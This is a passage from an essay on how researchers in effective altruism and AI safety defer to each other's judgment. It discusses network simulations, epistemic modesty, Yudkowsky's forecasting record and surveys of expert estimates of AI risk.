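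When every doctor sees every result, one run of unlucky results can put them all off the new drug. If they form a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results, those unlucky results spread more slowly, so some doctors are more likely to keep using the new drug long enough to show that it is better.

This advantage, known as the Zollman effect, turned out to be fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. With ten doctors and a new drug that worked 51% of the time, the ring reached the right answer less than 2% more often than the fully connected group. Once the drug worked 52.5% of the time, there was no difference. With a hundred doctors and Zollman's original 50.1%, the ring was right in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds,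 compared with 20 for the connected group.

The effect was noticeable only when the group was small, data were scarce and the options were hard to tell apart. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues thought a group had better remedies than ignoring good data. It could include some stubborn people who keep testing the unpopular option, or it could demand more data before settling on an answer.

Research on controlling AI systems that don't exist yet fits those narrow conditions fairly well, since few people have worked on it and they get little feedback. But the doctors in Zollman's model never defer to each other; they share results, and each draws her own conclusion. The model therefore shows that early agreement can be harmful even without deference, but it doesn't measure how much worse the harm gets when people copy conclusions.

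Results from newer models of communication are also mixed. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026), a theoretical paper about people who learn by watching what others decide, includes the result that extra connections can help or hurt, depending on the information people start with. In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) simulated a hundred honest agents who reasoned perfectly. Each started with one piece of evidence about which of two claims was true, and they passed their best evidence on to one another. Exchanging a lot of evidence brought the whole group to the truth when agents met at random, but the same amount split the group into two camps and gave the least accurate results when agents mostly met others who agreed with them.

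The split happened because agents chose what to share in proportion to what they already believed. Those who leaned towards the wrong answer mostly shared evidence for it, and mostly with others who leaned the same way. A commenter on Clarke's post had noticed something similar in conversations about AI. You may think someone's technical reasons persuaded you, but that person chose which reasons to give you and might have left out the counterarguments. Asking for reasons instead of conclusions therefore only partly protects you from deferring without knowing it.

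### Saying that you are deferring

Shlegeris and Benson-Tilsen both want people to be open about what they take on trust. This works well against double counting. If three of the four people in the earlier example say where they got their forecast, you will stay at 43%.

Announcing that one is deferring helps the hundred researchers less. The fourth already knows that the third would have chosen A regardless of her own evidence, so he learns nothing from her announcement. He needs to know what that evidence was. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen asks people to share their independent impression as well as their all-things-considered view. If the third researcher shares that her evidence favors B, and the fourth also has evidence for B, he sees two pieces of evidence on each side and can follow his own. The impression and the overall view are hard to keep separate, and one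 of Clarke's commenters found that they blend over time.

Benson-Tilsen also has more everyday suggestions. If someone challenges a belief you got from Carol, you can send them to debate Carol, and they should treat that as respectable. If you repeat a claim from a study, you should name the study, because a listener may know that its analysis was wrong. He thinks people hide their deference partly to sound smart, and partly because some communities expect you to defend a claim in debate or give it up.

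His experience as a mentor suggests that these habits are hard to teach. At workshops, newcomers asked established experts what was important and what they should work on. He tried to make them see that they were downloading a consensus, but never figured out how. He says he uses his own tools only a little. Neither he nor Shlegeris offers evidence that adopting them would improve a group's beliefs.

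Benson-Tilsen's main example is his own field. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he said it might help researchers understand which kinds of agent are possible and how to set an AI's values. He now wishes he had first said that he did it mainly because Yudkowsky was working on it, it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. He considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the risk of extinction from AGI, but believes that the people who followed Yudkowsky put too much into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build AGI. He blames deference for this, but thinks it would have been enough for them to say that they were deferring: "We don't have to stop deferring, to avoid this correlated failure."

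Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, thought this was a bad example of unavoidable deference. He had argued at the time against several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgments, including the hope that a small team could win the race to build AGI and make it safe. Dai thought that anyone planning to spend a career on AI safety could first have become an expert on these strategic questions by reading what Yudkowsky and others had written, looking for missing considerations, and forming their own judgment.

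Benson-Tilsen answered that each of these questions could take at least a career, and that a young person starting out had no chance of mastering them all. He also agreed with much of the criticism, and between about 2016 and 2019 had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. His post was about what to do with the deference that remains after people have followed that advice. Dai accepted that he had partly misunderstood this, but still asked why so many people hadn't formed their own view. He wondered whether it was their age, Yudkowsky's confident way of writing, or the fact that some of them worked for an organisation he had founded. Benson-Tilsen said being paid had made him feel more obliged not to defer.

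Dai's argument is stronger in this particular case. Openness would have shown outsiders that the apparent agreement on technical work came largely from one person, and they could have aimed their criticism at him. But Dai had already published such criticism, and it hadn't changed the field's direction. A hundred researchers who know that the case for a project rests on one man's judgment will still all work on it if they each think it is the best option. To get some of them working on something else, the field needs people who check the judgment for themselves, or people willing to pursue a less popular option, like Nanda's newcomer who picks a researcher at random.

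## Whom should one defer to, and how much?

Shlegeris advised deferring to people in EA who know more, and assumed that people who have been in EA longer generally have better opinions. Richard Ngo replied that this fails wherever EA as a whole is wrong. If the Against Malaria Foundation does less about poverty than standard aid programmes, or if AI risk isn't a big deal, then the longest-serving members have the worst opinions on those questions, and nobody in the community will notice because they all share the mistake.

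Shlegeris answered that he had meant on average, and asked whether the correlation between members' opinions had any important implications. Ngo said it was odd for a discussion of deference to consider only deferring to other people in EA, since the people with good opinions may be outside it.

Another commenter, Linch Zhang, wondered whether EA should accept the risk that its members are all wrong in the same way. Investors don't mind if one startup bets everything on its own assumptions, because they own shares in many others, and EA could likewise be seen as one of many attempts to do good. Ngo answered that a startup eventually gets tested against reality, whereas a movement that is wrong may keep absorbing resources and spending them on the wrong thing.

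David Manheim answered Shlegeris's question more directly, arguing that outside opinions become more valuable when insiders tend to make the same errors, even if outsiders are slightly less accurate on average. If two insiders each have a typical error of 10 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of their estimates has a typical error of about 9.5 points. Replacing one insider with an outsider whose typical error is 12 points, and whose errors are uncorrelated with the other insider's, lowers that to about 7.8.

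### The case for modesty

Some people would defer much more than Shlegeris would. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that your own conviction should count for no more than that of anyone else who is equally well placed to judge.

Lewis starts with Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good judges and have told each other everything they know about a certain tree. Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Adam and Beatrice have no such reason either, so Lewis thinks they should also say 60%. If Adam then moves the average back towards his own view because of the shape of the leaves, he counts that evidence twice, since he already took it into account when he arrived at 80%.

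Lewis then considers more people. If *n* people make unbiased guesses with independent errors, the typical error of their average is smaller than that of a single guess by a factor of √*n*. Averaging ten guesses therefore cuts the typical error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. He then drops the assumption that everyone is equally good. Experts usually know more and have thought for longer, and once you can see an atomic clock, you gain nothing by also checking your sundial. He recommends finding the people most likely to know the answer, believing them if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't.

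He allows few exceptions. Economists who disagree about minimum wages all know the argument that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, so a student who has just learned it should not assume it settles the question. Someone who dismisses the experts as biased still has to explain why their own judgment would be better.

Averaging can go wrong when people have different evidence, as a commenter called Emrik pointed out in a discussion of Joey Savoie's *Deference Culture in EA* (2022). For example, two geologists both start with a 10% chance that there is oil under a field. They run independent tests, and one raises her estimate to 50% while the other raises his to 30%. The average is 40%, but this ignores that each test was separate evidence for oil. The second geologist's test raised the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9. If the first geologist applies that factor to her own even odds,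 she gets 79%. Adam and Beatrice had already shared their evidence, so they don't have this problem, but most people who disagree haven't done that.

Modesty may also harm the group. In an unpublished simulation, a commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* had people guess a cow's weight one after another, each using the rule

guess = *D* × (crowd's average so far) + (1 − *D*) × (own observation).

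The larger *D* was, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. Individual guesses were most accurate when *D* was about 78%. Below that level, anyone could do better by copying the average and leaving the observing to others, so everyone was tempted to defer more than was good for the crowd. The exact figure depends on the model. The problem would disappear if people announced their own observations. Lewis recommends something similar, that people report their independent impressions and keep the modest view mainly for their own use.

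The main reply came from people who sided with Yudkowsky, whose book *Inadequate Equilibria* criticised modesty at about the same time. Lewis summarised their position as the view that experts fail fairly often, for reasons such as bad incentives, and that a sensible outsider can reliably tell when they do. He thought the record of the rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong, counted heavily against this view. He credited them with one big success, on AI, and little else, and said that academic decision theorists who had seen MIRI's work were lukewarm about it at best. His opponent in the comments thought the rationalists' record was very strong, and said that new ideas can take decades to spread through a field.

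AI's progress since 2017 makes the one big win look much bigger. But it is still one case, and a field may be slow to accept an idea because the idea is bad.

### Knowing where a belief came from

Philip Trammell used to think that people in EA should give each other's opinions no more weight than anyone else's. In *Ingroup Deference*, he makes an exception for members who know how the group came to its beliefs.

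Trammell rejects a more common excuse for trusting insiders, which is that outsiders haven't studied the arguments. People sometimes use it to dismiss the opinion of Mark Zuckerberg, who is much less worried about AI than Yudkowsky. Trammell's answer relies on a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people start from the same prior beliefs and update them perfectly on what they learn, and this is common knowledge between them (each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on). Then they can't knowingly disagree about a probability. They don't have to share their evidence, because the less informed person will update on the other's opinion. So if Zuckerberg knows Yudkowsky's opinion and still disagrees, a difference in knowledge can't fully explain it. One of them may have worse priors or reason worse, and it isn't obvious which. Trammell adds that Sikh scholars presumably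 know the arguments about Sikhism best, but they shouldn't ignore that most other people find it too implausible to study.

In a numerical example of his exception, half the population are sceptics, who initially give some event a probability of 1/3, and half are enthusiasts, who give it 1/2. Everyone knows that a researcher has looked into it. Her research had a 10% chance of justifying raising the probability by 1/6, a 10% chance of justifying lowering it by 1/6, and an 80% chance of showing nothing. She now gives the event a probability of 1/2.

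She could be a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing, and the latter is eight times as likely. A stranger should therefore go up by only 1/9 × 1/6 = 1/54, or just under two percentage points. A friend who remembers what she used to think can do better:

| What the listener knows | Listener who began at 33% | Listener who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only her conclusion | 35% | 52% |
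| She began as a sceptic | 50% | 67% |
| She began as an enthusiast | 33% | 50% |

A friend who knows she began as a sceptic can move to at least 50% without deciding which starting point is right.

Trammell thinks many people in EA started with ordinary views on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth and changed their minds after a lot of research, so he gives their opinion significantly more weight than other people's. On extinction from AI, he gives it only slightly more, because many of them were worried before there was much research, and those who found the worry crazy tended to leave. On polyamory, he gives it less, because he thinks EA attracts people who are open to unusual ideas, and he sees no sign that they have studied relationships more than anyone else.

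A commenter, probably Ngo, objected that people in EA had been open to science-fiction possibilities before thinking much about them, and that these possibilities keep coming true. If so, their starting assumptions have earned some trust as well. Trammell replied that others can see the same track record, so an insider would need to know something about it that outsiders don't.

This reply is also a problem for his own best example. As he admits in a footnote, the reports on explosive growth are public, and investors have strong reasons to read them. He suggests that investors may think the scenario too improbable to look into, or that it wouldn't change how they invest. If neither is true, insiders can't attribute the disagreement to what they know.

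### Yudkowsky's track record

Deferring doesn't have to involve any averaging. As Rice notes in *Epistemic deference*, one can just pick a single person. In 2022, Yudkowsky began to say publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel thought that many people, especially newcomers, were giving this too much weight. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he went through some of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions:

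- In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001, he apparently believed that his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would then improve itself, without needing much computing power. He thought economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson put more emphasis on computing power and data, which have been central to progress since.

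Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had important gaps, although Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% at the time. Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He still considered the risk extremely serious.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. One commenter on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* thought that a list of failures shouldn't have such a neutral title. Another pointed out that the 2001 forecast had come with the words "only a guess", and Yudkowsky had long since disowned his writing from that period. Garfinkel later accepted that he hadn't done enough to weigh the failures against Yudkowsky's expertise, but he still thought Yudkowsky had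 a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

Ngo thought Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but that people should still defer to his general direction more than to almost anyone else's. He argued that top experts are often badly calibrated (things they call 90% likely happen much less than 90% of the time) even when they have very good models of their field. Someone who breaks new ground will make some bad predictions, while cautious people avoid them by making few big claims. Yudkowsky may also look worse because he states his independent impressions, while others state views they have already moderated by deferring. Ngo wanted people to work out what each worldview implies they should do and then find a compromise, which would make the exact probabilities matter much less.

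Rohin Shah disagreed, because people deciding what to do now often need the number. He took Yudkowsky's estimate of the probability of doom from AI to be about 99.99%. If that is right, work to prevent extinction from a pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000, since AI kills everyone in the others. If the risk from AI is below 50%, the same work loses less than half its value. Garfinkel likewise distinguished between an unusually innovative thinker and someone whose probabilities deserve unusual weight. A researcher can safely learn a lot from an overconfident pioneer's ideas, but the overconfidence matters more to a funder choosing between AI and pandemics.

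### Three rules for how much to defer

Savoie, who starts charities, proposed that people defer less as they learn more. Someone who has read one book about EA and wants to give away a tenth of their income is wise to follow the charity evaluator GiveWell. Someone who has spent years in the movement and knows of overlooked opportunities should investigate them, even though professional grantmakers have more experience. Savoie would also defer less on questions that depend on values, such as how much extra income is as valuable as saving a life.

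Stefan Schubert replied that many people in EA defer too little. He thought people should generally give their own beliefs about an action's effects the same weight as other people's, and that nearly everyone gives their own more. Savoie answered that experienced people had advised against founding some extremely valuable organisations, and gave as examples the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and his own organisation, Charity Entrepreneurship. FTX collapsed five months later and its founder was later convicted of fraud, so that example now supports Schubert's view.

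In *Deferring* (2022), the philosopher and mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two kinds of deference. One is adopting someone's view because you think they know better. The other, deference to authority, is going along with a view because you have agreed to, as when you follow your boss's plan while thinking another would be better. He recommends the first kind when you are starting to learn an established subject, or when you need a good answer on a topic you don't hope to master. He is less sure about it in young fields without agreed measures of progress. He values deference to authority because large projects need it, but thinks it does the most damage when people confuse it with the first kind and start to believe what their employer only wanted them to assume.

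Michael Plant found the post "chilling" at a time when EA had a lot of new money and its central organisations seemed to be pushing longtermism. He said that when he talked about measuring wellbeing, people often told him they couldn't think of any objections but would defer to GiveWell anyway. Cotton-Barratt said he was trying to prevent this sort of thing, and agreed that "delegating choices" might be a better name for deferring to authority. By Cotton-Barratt's account, these people had no reason to obey GiveWell and could only be trusting its knowledge, so they should have wanted to find out whether it had an answer to Plant.

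In comments on both posts, Emrik suggested that how much one should defer depends on one's role. People who make big decisions should use all the evidence they can get, including other people's opinions. Explorers, who look for new ideas, should try not to end up believing what everyone else believes. Experts whom others rely on should be reluctant to move towards one another's opinions, so that they remain safe to defer to. Most people play more than one of these roles.

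This rule conflicts with Savoie's when a donor is experienced. Savoie wants her to rely more on her own judgment because she knows a lot, while Emrik would have her defer to other people because she is spending money. Savoie's advice seems better if the donor can find something the grantmakers have missed, and Emrik's if she is choosing among options they have already studied.

### When the experts disagree

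All three rules are hard to apply when the experts disagree. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, so some estimates must have been much higher than the median. Shlegeris, discussing the results, put the chance of an AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%. In an earlier forecasting tournament that included specialists and skilled general forecasters, the middle 90% of estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who said exactly zero.

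The 59 agreed much more about timing. Half gave a date between about 2032 and 2037 for a 50% chance of AGI. But one commenter pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety, so some of this agreement may come from who joins the field. Emrik described a similar problem, the "paradox of expert opinion", in which the people who know most about a hypothesis are often those drawn to the subject because they believed it.

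The field is also small and closely connected. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (Transformer, December 2025), Celia Ford reported that its researchers and funders often work in the same few buildings, and that some researchers live with and date only each other. One funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder, had given over $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. When David Krueger, an AI professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in mainstream venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

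Ford accepts that this has advantages, since researchers who know each other can share results quickly, while even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. But she thinks ideas get too little scrutiny, and some insiders agree. Her April 2026 follow-up, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, cites a survey from two years earlier in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named the community's big mistakes. Insularity was one of their main complaints.

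Outsiders don't agree either. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that even experts are often sceptical of research on alignment and catastrophic risk. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the middle half of the answers for when AI could do all human work ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. That is a more demanding milestone than AGI, and the answers are three years old. Even so, a newcomer who follows Manheim's advice to give outsiders some weight will probably be much less sure about the date than the 59 specialists were.
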